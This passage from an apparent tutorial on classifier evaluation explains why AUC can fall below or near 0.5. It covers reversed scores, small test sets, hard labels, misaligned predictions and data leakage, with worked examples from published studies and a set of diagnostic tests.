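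The problem appeared again with MBCdeg on the simulated data from the SFMEB paper. MBCdeg had very low AUCs in four settings, all with at least 60% of genes differing, and changing the number of clusters did not help. Under pROC's default, an AUC of 0.2 from this failure would have appeared as 0.8.

AUC can also fall below 0.5 when a relationship reverses between training and testing. Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on data from a year when most fraud involved large payments, so the model gives large payments high scores. The bank then blocks suspicious large payments, and criminals switch to small ones. If payment size is the model's main input, most fraudulent payments in the following year will score below most legitimate ones. The AUC on that year's data would be below 0.5 even though the labels, scores and calculation are correct.

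A developer might first notice this when two evaluations give different results. Cross-validation within the first year would give a high AUC because the training and test folds share the same kind of fraud, while testing on the second year would give a low one. If the labels had been swapped throughout the scoring code, both AUCs would be low.

### Why reversing the scores is not a repair

Reversing a model's scores changes an AUC of 0.2 to 0.8. If a developer reverses them because the test AUC was low, they have used the test labels to choose the model, and that test can no longer give a fair estimate of performance. Reversing the scores whenever the AUC is below 0.5 guarantees a result of at least 0.5, even for a model that ranks at random. pROC's automatic choice of direction has the same upward bias.

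Reversing the scores would be especially misleading after leave-one-out cross-validation. The baseline that predicts the training mean would go from an AUC of 0 to a perfect 1, even though it ignores every patient's characteristics. The final model, trained on all the data, would give every new patient the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5 with or without the reversal.

Reversing MBCdeg's scores would fix the failed runs but ruin the successful ones. A researcher with real data could not tell which kind of run they had without already knowing which genes truly differ. The bank could reverse its fraud scores, but large payments might still be risky in some branches, and criminals might change their methods again. Retraining on recent fraud would be safer than reversing the scores, which assumes that every pattern in the old data has reversed.

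A developer can legitimately correct reversed scores when the reason for the correction does not depend on the test result. If the code passes the probability of being healthy to a function that takes the probability of illness, the developer should correct the code, and the new AUC is valid. This correction would be right even if the faulty AUC had been 0.6. If a low AUC is the only evidence that the scores are reversed, the developer can treat reversal as a hypothesis, set the new direction in advance, and test it on cases not used to choose it.

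## When AUC sits at or near 0.5

An AUC near 0.5 has three common explanations: the model can't rank the cases, the test set has too few positives to show whether it can, or a fault in the evaluation hid a good ranking. An average over folds can also fall near 0.5 because the software counted folds without positives as 0. The number of positives is worth checking first, because a short formula gives the range of AUCs that luck alone produces.

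### How far luck can move AUC

If a model's scores are unrelated to the outcome, its AUC will typically miss 0.5 by about one standard error, which for P positives and N negatives is

√((P + N + 1) / (12PN)).

The formula comes from the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney test, a standard rank test for comparing two groups. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that this test estimates AUC. The 12 comes from the variance of the share of negatives that score below a given positive. Without any signal, that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. AUC is the average of this share over all P positives, so its variance is about 1/(12P), plus a little because the number of negatives is finite.

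With 10 positives and 990 negatives, the standard error of a useless model's AUC is 0.092. About 95% of useless models would have an AUC between 0.32 and 0.68, so one could easily have an AUC of 0.35 or 0.65. The table gives the same calculation for other test sets with 1% positives.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | Range for 95% of useless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 495 | 0.130 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
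| 10 | 990 | 0.092 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 50 | 4,950 | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.029 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 0.009 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Adding negatives barely reduces the standard error. With 10 positives, going from 990 negatives to 99,990 lowers it only from 0.092 to 0.091.

A model with some ability can also score 0.5 or lower by chance. Under Hanley and McNeil's second formula, which covers such models, a model with a true AUC of 0.60 would do so about one time in seven on a test set with 10 positives and 990 negatives. Both formulas treat the cases as independent, but ten positive recordings from the same patient provide much less information than recordings from ten positive patients.

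### A test set of six patients

Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Risk Stratification of Hippocampal Atrophy in Alzheimer’s Disease*, trained on 20 patients and had an even smaller test set, with only six. They predicted which of the 26 patients would lose volume fastest in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They split the patients at the median, so the outcome was not rare.

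A support vector machine, a logistic regression and a ridge classifier gave identical classifications, with a recall of 1.000 for high-risk patients and 0.667 for low-risk patients. Their AUCs were 0.667, 0.889 and 1.000, respectively. The scores for each class are consistent with a test set of three high-risk and three low-risk patients. Pairing each high-risk patient with each low-risk patient gives nine pairs, and the AUCs equal 6/9, 8/9 and 9/9.

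Each model flagged all three high-risk patients and one low-risk patient. The other two low-risk patients scored below everyone flagged, which accounts for six correct pairs. The remaining three pairs compare the flagged low-risk patient with each high-risk patient. If the flags follow the scores, the support vector machine ranked the flagged low-risk patient above all three high-risk patients, the logistic regression above one of them, and the ridge classifier below all three. The difference between the support vector machine's AUC of 0.667 and the ridge classifier's 1.000 therefore comes from how they ranked one patient.

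Three positives and three negatives can be ranked in 20 orders. A model that ranks at random has a 5% chance of an AUC of 1, a 10% chance of at least 0.889 and a 35% chance of at least 0.667. Christodoulou and colleagues advise caution because the test set is so small, but also suggest that the agreement between models shows a stable signal. The agreement is weak evidence of that, because three linear models with the same four inputs and the same 20 training patients would tend to agree even if they had all learned a chance pattern.

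### The number of positives and their share

*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) examines whether AUC becomes unreliable because positives are a small share of the data or because there are few of them. The simulations used health records with 149 predictors, in which 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt. Minus (2023) describes the method in detail in *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, a thesis on an earlier version of the work. Minus trained logistic regressions, ridge regressions and random forests on samples of 5,000 to 1 million people, with 0.46% to 1.84% positives, and compared each model's cross-validated AUC with its AUC on a separate test set of 1 million people.

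The errors depended on the number of positives: 460 positives gave similar results whether they came from 50,000 people or 100,000. With fewer than 200 positives, the cross-validated AUC often differed from the test AUC by more than 0.1. With 46 positives, the cross-validated AUCs of ridge regression spanned about 0.25, and the middle half spanned about 0.05. The no-signal formula would give about 0.06 for the middle half, so sampling noise is enough to explain the spread. With 1,000 positives, the cross-validated AUC had almost no bias.

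Having few positives makes a model harder to train and to test. In many runs with 23 training positives, logistic regression had a test AUC below 0.5. Luck in the test set cannot explain this, because each test set had more than 4,000 positives. The predictors contained a signal, since ridge regression and random forests did almost as well with few training positives as with more. Logistic regression failed because it had to estimate 149 weights from 23 positives. An AUC of 0.5 on a large test set therefore shows that one trained model cannot rank the cases, but a different model might succeed with the same data.

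*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) includes an even harder scenario, with 200 simulated people and about six positives. A model that knew everyone's true risk would have an AUC between 0.77 and 0.83, so a chance-level AUC there could not mean the outcome was unpredictable. The study counts failed fits in this scenario as results. Leaving them out would make fragile methods look better than they are.

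#### Recall and precision in the same simulations

Minus also measured recall and precision at thresholds set to flag roughly the top 10%, 5% or 1% of people. Like AUC, recall became more reliable as the number of positives grew. The reliability of specificity depended on the number of negatives.

Precision, accuracy and F1 depended on prevalence even in large samples. A larger sample gives a more exact estimate of precision, but it cannot offset the effect of rarity that Bayes' rule describes.

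Small samples could also make the threshold fail. In one simulation with 5,000 people and 0.46% positives, the lowest cross-validated accuracy for logistic regression was 0.0046. That equals the prevalence, so the model must have flagged everyone, although the threshold was meant to flag about 5%. The accuracy of the other two methods never fell below 0.939.

### What a true AUC of 0.5 means

With enough positives and a sound evaluation, an AUC near 0.5 usually means that the scores contain little useful information. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) compared eleven ways of judging whether computer-generated text is faithful to its source. One of them, BLEU, counts shared sequences of words and had AUCs of 0.486 and 0.493 on two of the nine data sets. A language model called ANLI had AUCs of 0.838 and 0.779 on the same two, so the labels were usable. BLEU reached 0.846 on another data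 set, so the scoring code could handle its output. Most likely, word overlap is only weakly related to faithfulness in those two data sets.

On the second, BLEU still had 89.8% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for ANLI. Three other methods also scored 89.8%, which suggests that all four put nearly every text in the more common class.

Positives and negatives can have different score distributions even when the AUC is 0.5. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the rank test checks only whether the AUC is 0.5, which is a narrower question than whether the distributions are the same. Suppose the scores of 100 positives and 9,900 negatives follow bell curves with the same centre, but the positives have twice the standard deviation. This could happen if both very high and very low blood sugar are signs of a disease. A positive is as likely to score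 above a negative as below it, so the AUC is 0.5. But about 7 positives and 13 negatives score more than three of the negatives' standard deviations above the centre. Flagging these 20 or so cases would give a precision of about a third, compared with a prevalence of 1%.

The no-signal formula does not fit this case either, because it assumes that both classes' scores come from the same distribution, as SLDS LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* explains. With 10 positives and many negatives, the standard error here would be about 0.12 instead of the 0.09 that the formula gives.

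### Faults that lead to 0.5

Several faults can give a good model an AUC of about 0.5. The table shows how some of them would affect the 10,000-case example from earlier sections, where 100 cases are positive and the bell-curve scores give an AUC of 0.96.

| Fault | AUC | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.949 |
| Every case gets the same low score | exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0.990 |
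| All predictions are matched to the wrong cases | about 0.5 | about 0.06 | about 0.934 |
| Only the AUC calculation uses the wrong matches | about 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.949 |

#### Constant scores

A model that gives every case the same score, as the majority-class baseline does, has an AUC of exactly 0.5. This can happen when the penalty on a model's weights is too strong, when a decision tree never splits, or when predicted risks are rounded. For example, if the outcome affects 1 case in 1,000 and no predicted risk reaches 0.005, rounding to two decimals turns every risk into 0.00.

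An AUC reported as 0.5000 is much better evidence of constant scores than one reported as 0.50. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a random ranking without ties has about a 4% chance of an AUC that rounds to 0.50, but only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of an AUC of exactly 0.5.

#### Hard labels instead of scores

Many libraries have one function that returns scores and another that returns yes-or-no predictions, known as hard labels. If a developer passes the hard labels to the AUC function, most of the ranking disappears. A flagged positive still ranks above an unflagged negative, but cases with the same label tie.

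In the 10,000-case example, the 80 flagged positives beat the 9,405 unflagged negatives in 752,400 pairs. Another 227,700 pairs are ties and count as half. The total is 866,250 out of 990,000, or 0.875. In general,

AUC from hard labels = (recall + specificity) / 2.

For a rare outcome, specificity is often close to 1 and recall at the default threshold close to 0, so the result is close to 0.5. The table shows the formula's results at several thresholds for the same scores, whose real AUC is 0.96.

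| True alarms | False alarms | Recall | Specificity | AUC from hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 495 | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.875 |
| 56 | 99 | 0.56 | 0.990 | 0.775 |
| 27 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.999 | 0.634 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.510 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Readers can check for this fault by comparing the published AUC with the average of the published recall and specificity. The check also works when all three are averaged over the same folds. For the heart-failure random forest from the first section, a recall of 0 and a specificity of 0.97 average to 0.485. Its published AUC was 0.62, so the AUC must have come from real scores.

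An AUC that matches the average of sensitivity and specificity can be correct if the test is meant to give a yes-or-no answer. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) discusses a test that flags patients with a coronary calcium score of at least 10. Its sensitivity was 0.82 and its specificity 0.68. Their average is 0.75, close to the published AUC of 0.748. That AUC describes the yes-or-no test. If the underlying scores followed bell curves of equal width, their AUC would be about 0.84.

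#### Misaligned predictions

A developer can match predictions to the wrong cases, for example by sorting the predictions by date and the labels by patient number, then joining the two lists row by row. Each positive case then gets the score of a more or less random case. The AUC varies around 0.5, as it would for a useless model, although the scores look normal.

Accuracy hardly reveals the problem. The model in the example still flags 575 cases, but on average only about six now count as true positives. Its accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points because most cases are negative whatever their order. If only the AUC calculation uses the wrong matches, recall stays at 0.80 and the AUC falls below 0.76, the minimum possible with the model's recall and specificity.

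Partial misalignment is harder to recognize because a reader could easily mistake the resulting AUC for that of a mediocre model. If one label goes missing halfway through a randomly ordered file, every later prediction is off by one row. About half the positives keep their own scores and the rest get another row's, so the AUC falls from 0.96 to about 0.73.

#### Inputs lost at test time

A model can also lose its inputs between training and testing. Suppose a hospital renames its laboratory columns, and the software fills the missing columns with their training averages. If the model used only laboratory results, every patient gets the same score and the AUC is exactly 0.5. If it also used age, the AUC falls to what the model can reach using age alone.

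Cross-validation on the original data would still give a high AUC, because those files have the old column names. But a large drop from cross-validation to a new test set can also occur because the new patients are different, so the drop alone is not enough to identify the fault.

### Two odd results in a knee-injury study

Jauhiainen, Kauppi and colleagues (2022) published a table in *Predicting ACL Injury Using Machine Learning* with two results that need this kind of reading. They tried to predict tears of the knee's anterior cruciate ligament among 791 elite female handball and soccer players, 60 of whom tore it. They repeated five-fold cross-validation 100 times, with a different split each time.

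As a control, they also trained models on shuffled labels and tested them on the real labels. In another version, they undersampled, deleting uninjured players from the training data until the two classes were the same size. The table gives the mean AUC and its standard deviation over the 100 repetitions.

| Model | Real labels | Shuffled training labels | Real labels, undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|
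| Logistic regression | 0.61 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Random forest | 0.57 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.63 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.58 ± 0.03 |

#### The 0.50 with no spread

The undersampled random forest had an AUC of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.00. If the forest had ranked players at random, its AUC would have varied by about 0.04 according to the no-signal formula, and the AUCs of models trained on shuffled labels did vary by about that much. A forest that gave every player the same score would explain the result better.

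The study's settings suggest how these AUCs could have arisen. Each training set contained about 48 injured players, so undersampling left about 96 players in total. The researchers set the minimum size of each final group, or leaf, of a tree to between 50 and 150 players. Splitting 96 players into two groups of at least 50 is impossible, so every tree would have given all players the same score.

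Jauhiainen and colleagues do not discuss this result, so the explanation is inferred from their description. They were surprised that the ordinary forest's AUC on its training data was as high as 0.98 with such large leaves, so the software may not have applied the leaf-size setting as described. Either way, the 0.50 is poor evidence that undersampling harms random forests. The other three models had AUCs of 0.57 or 0.58 with undersampling, so the reduced data still contained some signal.

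#### The 0.58 with shuffled labels

Shuffling the training labels should have brought the average AUC to about 0.5. It did for the support vector machines, but logistic regression averaged 0.58. The standard deviation was 0.03 over 100 repetitions, which gives the average a standard error of only about 0.003, so chance differences between shuffles cannot explain the gap from 0.5.

Real labels may have leaked into the training, for instance if the researchers tuned the model before shuffling. The code may instead have chosen the direction of the scores separately in each fold, which would give a useless model an average of about 0.57 here. But the other models show no sign of that, and they presumably went through the same scoring code. The average could also rise without any fault in the evaluation. Because the test labels stayed the same throughout, this would happen if models trained on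 shuffled labels tended to give higher scores to one kind of player and those players happened to have more injuries. The paper does not give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

Whatever the cause, 0.58 is a better baseline than 0.5 for this logistic regression. The model's real AUC of 0.61 is only 0.03 higher, which is one standard deviation of the shuffled results. The linear support vector machine's AUC was 0.13 above its shuffled average, more than three standard deviations.

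Jauhiainen and colleagues report that all four models did significantly better with real labels than with shuffled ones. Their test compares 100 pairs of runs on the same 791 players, so with enough runs even a tiny difference could be significant. The support vector machine results are reasonable evidence of a weak signal, and the logistic regression results add little. The researchers concluded that the predictions were too poor for clinical use.

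The ± 0.02 beside most of the real-label results measures only how much the AUC changed when the same players were split into different folds. The uncertainty from having only 60 injured players is about twice as large, and repeating the cross-validation cannot reduce it.

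## Tests that separate a weak model from a broken evaluation

Seven tests can usually show whether an odd score comes from the model or from the evaluation. The table below contains invented results for trying them out. Its five models are unrelated to the lettered models in earlier sections, and they share a test set of 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive.

| Model | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
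| A | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.00 | undefined |
| C | 0.000 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| E | 0.500 | 0.00 | undefined |

Recall and specificity limit the values AUC can take, and those limits are enough to judge models A and C. Model A flags 571 cases, of which 80 are positive and 491 are negative, and those 491 are only 5% of all negatives. Its AUC can lie anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99, and its precision is low because the outcome is rare. Model C flags 310 cases, 62 of them positive, so its AUC must be at least about 0.60, and the printed AUC of 0.000 is impossible. The scores of models B, D and E are possible but need an explanation.

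The next table lists the tests from least to most effort. A leak is information that reaches the model during training but would not be available for a new case.

| Test | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Count the positives in every split | Folds without positives, resampled test data, swapped classes | Anything wrong with the scores |
| Read the warnings and logs | Undefined scores, failed calculations | Zeros printed without a warning |
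| Count the distinct scores | Constant scores, hard labels, heavy rounding | Reversed or misaligned scores |
| Recompute AUC from the saved scores | Placeholder zeros, wrong inputs to the AUC function | Errors already in the saved file |
| Negate the scores | Reversed scores, automatic choice of direction | The reason for a reversal |
| Score a perfect predictor and the majority-class baseline | Misaligned or reversed predictions, faulty formulas | Leaks |
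| Shuffle the labels and repeat everything | Leaks through data preparation that uses the labels | Inputs that give away the answer, duplicate records |

### Tests on the saved results

The first five tests need only the data, the log, and a file with the label and score of every test case.

The test data should contain 100 positives here, or 10 in each of ten stratified folds. If it contains 5,000, someone has balanced it, and the measured precision is a poor guide to precision in real use. This mistake is common. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on SMOTE, a popular method for adding artificial positives. It reviewed 110 papers that applied SMOTE or similar methods to practical problems, and 46 of them reported results on resampled test data.

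For model C, the log may contain a message that the model gives no probabilities or that the AUC calculation failed. The absence of such a message is weaker evidence, because users can switch warnings off. Some software also replaces undefined values by convention. Baygin and colleagues show that scikit-learn reports a Matthews correlation of 0.000 for a model that flags nobody, although the formula gives 0 / 0.

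Counting distinct scores separates model B from model E. Model B should have thousands of different scores, and if the highest is 0.31, a threshold of 0.5 explains why it flags nobody. If model E has one score for all 10,000 cases, the model is the problem. If it has thousands of different scores, the code probably passed hard labels, all "no", to the AUC function. The count also reveals rounding, which can change average precision a lot. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, rounding the scores to seven distinct values lowered it from 0.354 to 0.230.

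The second calculation of AUC should not share code with the first. A simple method is to rank all cases from the lowest score to the highest, giving tied cases their average rank. If R is the sum of the positives' ranks, P the number of positives and N the number of negatives, then

AUC = (R − P(P + 1) / 2) / (P × N).

In the six-case example from earlier sections, the positives have ranks 6 and 3.5, so AUC is (9.5 − 3) / 8 = 0.8125, as before. For model C, this calculation should give an AUC of at least 0.60 instead of 0.000. In their glaucoma study, Takada and colleagues went further by rebuilding every model in a second library, which also tests the training code.

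Negating the scores should change the AUC to exactly 1 minus its original value. An AUC of zero that is only a placeholder stays at zero, and software that chooses the direction automatically gives the same AUC both times. Model D's AUC becomes 0.91, and its flags also suggest a reversal. Only one of the 1,000 cases it flags is positive, when random flagging would find about ten. Random flagging would find one or none about once in 3,000 tries.

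Model D's ranking may be backwards because the developer used the wrong probability column, but leave-one-out cross-validation can also push AUC far below 0.5. Negating the scores cannot reveal the cause, so the developer should check the column order and read the records of the highest-scoring cases before changing anything.

Randomly wrong labels are harder to find than reversed ones. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if each label flips with probability p, the AUC becomes

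AUC × (1 − 2p) + p.

This formula gives 0.5 when half the labels flip and 1 − AUC when all do. It is accurate for classes of equal size but greatly understates the drop in AUC when the outcome is rare. If 1% of the labels flip in model A's test set, about 99 negatives are mislabelled as positive, alongside 99 correctly labelled positives. The AUC then falls from 0.91 to about 0.70, while the formula gives 0.90. Of the seven tests, only the count of positives could catch this, and only if the developer knew to expect about 100 instead of 198. Without knowing that, the developer could still catch the error by reading 20 of the records labelled positive, because about ten would be wrong.

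### Tests that rerun the analysis

A developer can test the evaluation with a perfect predictor in two ways. Passing the true labels to the scoring code as scores should give an AUC of 1. Adding the label to the inputs and retraining the model should give an AUC close to 1, and this version also tests the steps between the data file and the final score. In either test, an AUC near 0 points to reversed labels or scores, and one near 0.5 to misaligned predictions or lost inputs. If the perfect predictor works but the real model still scores 0.5, the fault is more likely in the model or its data. The majority-class baseline also checks the arithmetic, and should have an accuracy of 0.99 and an AUC of 0.5.

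Mozaffari and Nadi add checks based on changes that should not affect AUC, so if the AUC does change, the code has a fault. For example, if a model of eye movements ignores the order in which people looked at things, scrambling that order must leave its AUC exactly the same. Any developer can run a similar check by reordering the test file or doubling every score.

The test that takes the most computation is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis, including data preparation, input selection and tuning. With no real relationship left to learn, the AUC should usually average about 0.5. The shuffle has to come before the first step that uses the labels. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, shuffles only the training labels before retraining. Shuffling that late misses a leak from an earlier step, such as adding artificial positives before the split, because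 it also scrambles the leaked labels.

One run is enough to expose a large leak. With 100 positives, the AUC under shuffled labels varies by about 0.03 from run to run, so a value of 0.95 could not be chance. A leak that adds 0.02 would take many runs to detect, and averaging 50 runs reduces the standard error to about 0.004.

Shuffling the labels misses a leak that is already in the data. Suppose one input records a drug that doctors give only after the diagnosis. Shuffling breaks the link between the drug and the label, so the AUC falls to 0.5 and the analysis passes. Duplicate patients also go undetected, because the two copies usually get unrelated labels. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes an R package, calls the shuffling test "diagnostic rather than dispositive" and therefore combines it with searches for suspicious inputs and near-duplicates.

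### Faults that flatter a model

Developers are likely to check models B to E because their scores look odd. Suppose model A's true AUC is 0.89 and a leak has raised it to 0.91. Nothing in its row looks wrong, so few developers would spend a day rerunning the analysis. *PRAISE* recommends shuffling "when metrics are higher than expected", a condition model A would not meet. Developers who check only surprising scores will tend to fix the faults that lower their scores and keep the ones that raise them.

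Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much several faults raise a model's measured performance. The study trained each model twice using the same split, once correctly and once with a deliberate fault, for 600 comparisons on eight data sets.

| Fault | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, calculated before the split | +0.024 |
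| Using all the labels to choose inputs before the split | +0.019 |
| Copying 20% of the test cases into the training data | +0.015 |
| Scaling the inputs before the split | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values before the split | −0.001 |

An AUC that is 0.02 too high is easy to miss, but the difference can decide which model a paper recommends. The first fault in the table inflated AUC much more when categories were small, because a test case's own label made up a larger part of the category's average. For logistic regression, it added 0.059 to the AUC with about two cases per category and 0.006 with 50. At least 32% of the cases in every data set were positive, so the effects may differ for rare outcomes.

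The two harmless faults don't use the labels. *Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026) found the same pattern on 2,047 data sets, where fitting a chain of three preparation steps before the split changed AUC by −0.007. An auditor with limited time should therefore check first for duplicate records and for faults in the steps that use labels.

A plausible AUC can also reflect something other than what the evaluation was meant to measure. In one data set that Mozaffari and Nadi analysed, programmers read two short programs and answered comprehension questions. A classifier used the spread of their gaze to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.72. But most of the wrong answers concerned one program, whose code had a different shape on the screen. When Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the answers within each program, the AUC was still 0.71, so the classifier had mostly learned which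 program people were reading. Shuffling the answers across both programs would have hidden this, because it would also have broken the link between the program and the wrong answers.

### Premature birth

The best-documented case for a rare outcome involves the electrical recordings from the womb discussed earlier, which cover 300 pregnancies, including 38 premature births. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies that used these recordings. Eleven appeared to have added artificial positives before splitting the data. The researchers rebuilt all eleven and could match the published results only by repeating that mistake. The table covers the seven studies that reported an AUC.

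| Model | Published AUC | Rebuilt, artificial cases added before the split | Rebuilt, artificial cases added after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (first study) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest (first study) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine (second study) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
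| Random forest (second study) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

With so few positives, about 95% of useless models would have an AUC between 0.40 and 0.60. Most of the corrected results are therefore no better than a useless model could get by chance.

SMOTE creates each artificial positive at a random point on the line between a real positive and one of its nearest positive neighbours. If SMOTE is applied before the data is split, near-copies of the same cases end up in both the training and test sets.

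Vandewiele and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 10,000 cases with random inputs and random labels, 10% of them positive. The AUC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split and 0.48 when they applied it after. This is effectively the shuffling test, which would therefore have exposed the fault in the original studies. Counting the positives would also have exposed it in at least one of them, the paper that Fazekas and Kovács later tested, which had 244 positives instead of 38. Many of the flawed studies had appeared in high-profile journals, although a reviewer of Vandewiele and colleagues' paper called such errors "quite obvious".

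Other studies have continued to resample before splitting the data. Of the 110 papers that Intharah and colleagues read, 46 resampled all the data before splitting, 41 said they resampled only the training data, and 23 did not say. Adjusted for the number of papers in each period, the estimated share that resampled first is 37% (95% confidence interval 26% to 48%). The share was 38% up to 2020 and 33% since 2024, so there is little sign of improvement. They found eight studies that directly compared the two orders, and all eight reported inflated scores when resampling came first.

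Developers can avoid this leak by using class weights, which make errors on positives count for more during training without creating new cases. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested SMOTE and class weights in the same faulty order on data about customers leaving a phone company. Only SMOTE inflated the scores. The paper also cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 294 papers in 17 fields with documented leaks of various kinds.

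### What a results table should state

A good results table lets readers run some of these checks without the data. It gives the number of positives, a baseline, the uncertainty, and each threshold with the reason for choosing it, and it marks undefined values as undefined. Part of the five-model table could look like this:

| Model | Threshold | Recall | Precision | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
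| Majority-class baseline | None | 0 / 100 | undefined (0 / 0) | 0.50 |
| A | 0.08, chosen on validation data for a recall of 0.80 | 80 / 100 | 80 / 571 | 0.91 (0.87 to 0.95) |
| B | 0.50, software default | 0 / 100 | undefined (0 / 0) | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.96) |
| C | 0, software default | 62 / 100 | 62 / 310 | not calculated |

The developer should leave out Models D and E until the cause of their scores is known. If the caption gives the size of the test set, readers can work out the prevalence and each model's false positive rate and accuracy. The counts also show how certain each result is. Recalls of 80 out of 100 and 4 out of 5 are both 0.80, but the 95% interval is 0.71 to 0.87 for the first and 0.38 to 0.96 for the second.

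Intervals also have to reflect the number of independent people in the data. Baygin and colleagues give an invented example with 700 recordings from ten people and an accuracy of 0.857. Treating the recordings as independent gives an interval of 0.829 to 0.881, while resampling by person gives 0.677 to 0.916.

Current guidance covers most of this. Baygin and colleagues' 13-item checklist includes the number of cases in each class, the rule and data used to choose the threshold, intervals, and either the confusion matrix or a file of predictions. It includes a baseline only for average precision. For undefined scores, authors should name their software settings, which is less helpful to readers than printing "undefined". Under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, authors who corrected for class imbalance should explain why and how, and report any later recalibration.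 Intharah and colleagues' 15-item checklist for SMOTE research also includes results without resampling and with class weights or an adjusted threshold.

Most papers do not follow this guidance. Of the 110 papers in their survey, 92 reported accuracy, 48 reported AUC and only two reported the area under the precision-recall curve.

Leaks need separate reporting, because a paper can give every count and interval correctly and still have an inflated AUC. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, say that reporting ten-fold cross-validation is not enough, and that a study should also state what counts as an independent case and which data each preparation step used. Neither the 13-item nor the 15-item checklist includes results with shuffled labels. One extra row with those results would have exposed the fault in the premature-birth studies, though it would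 have taken some computing time.
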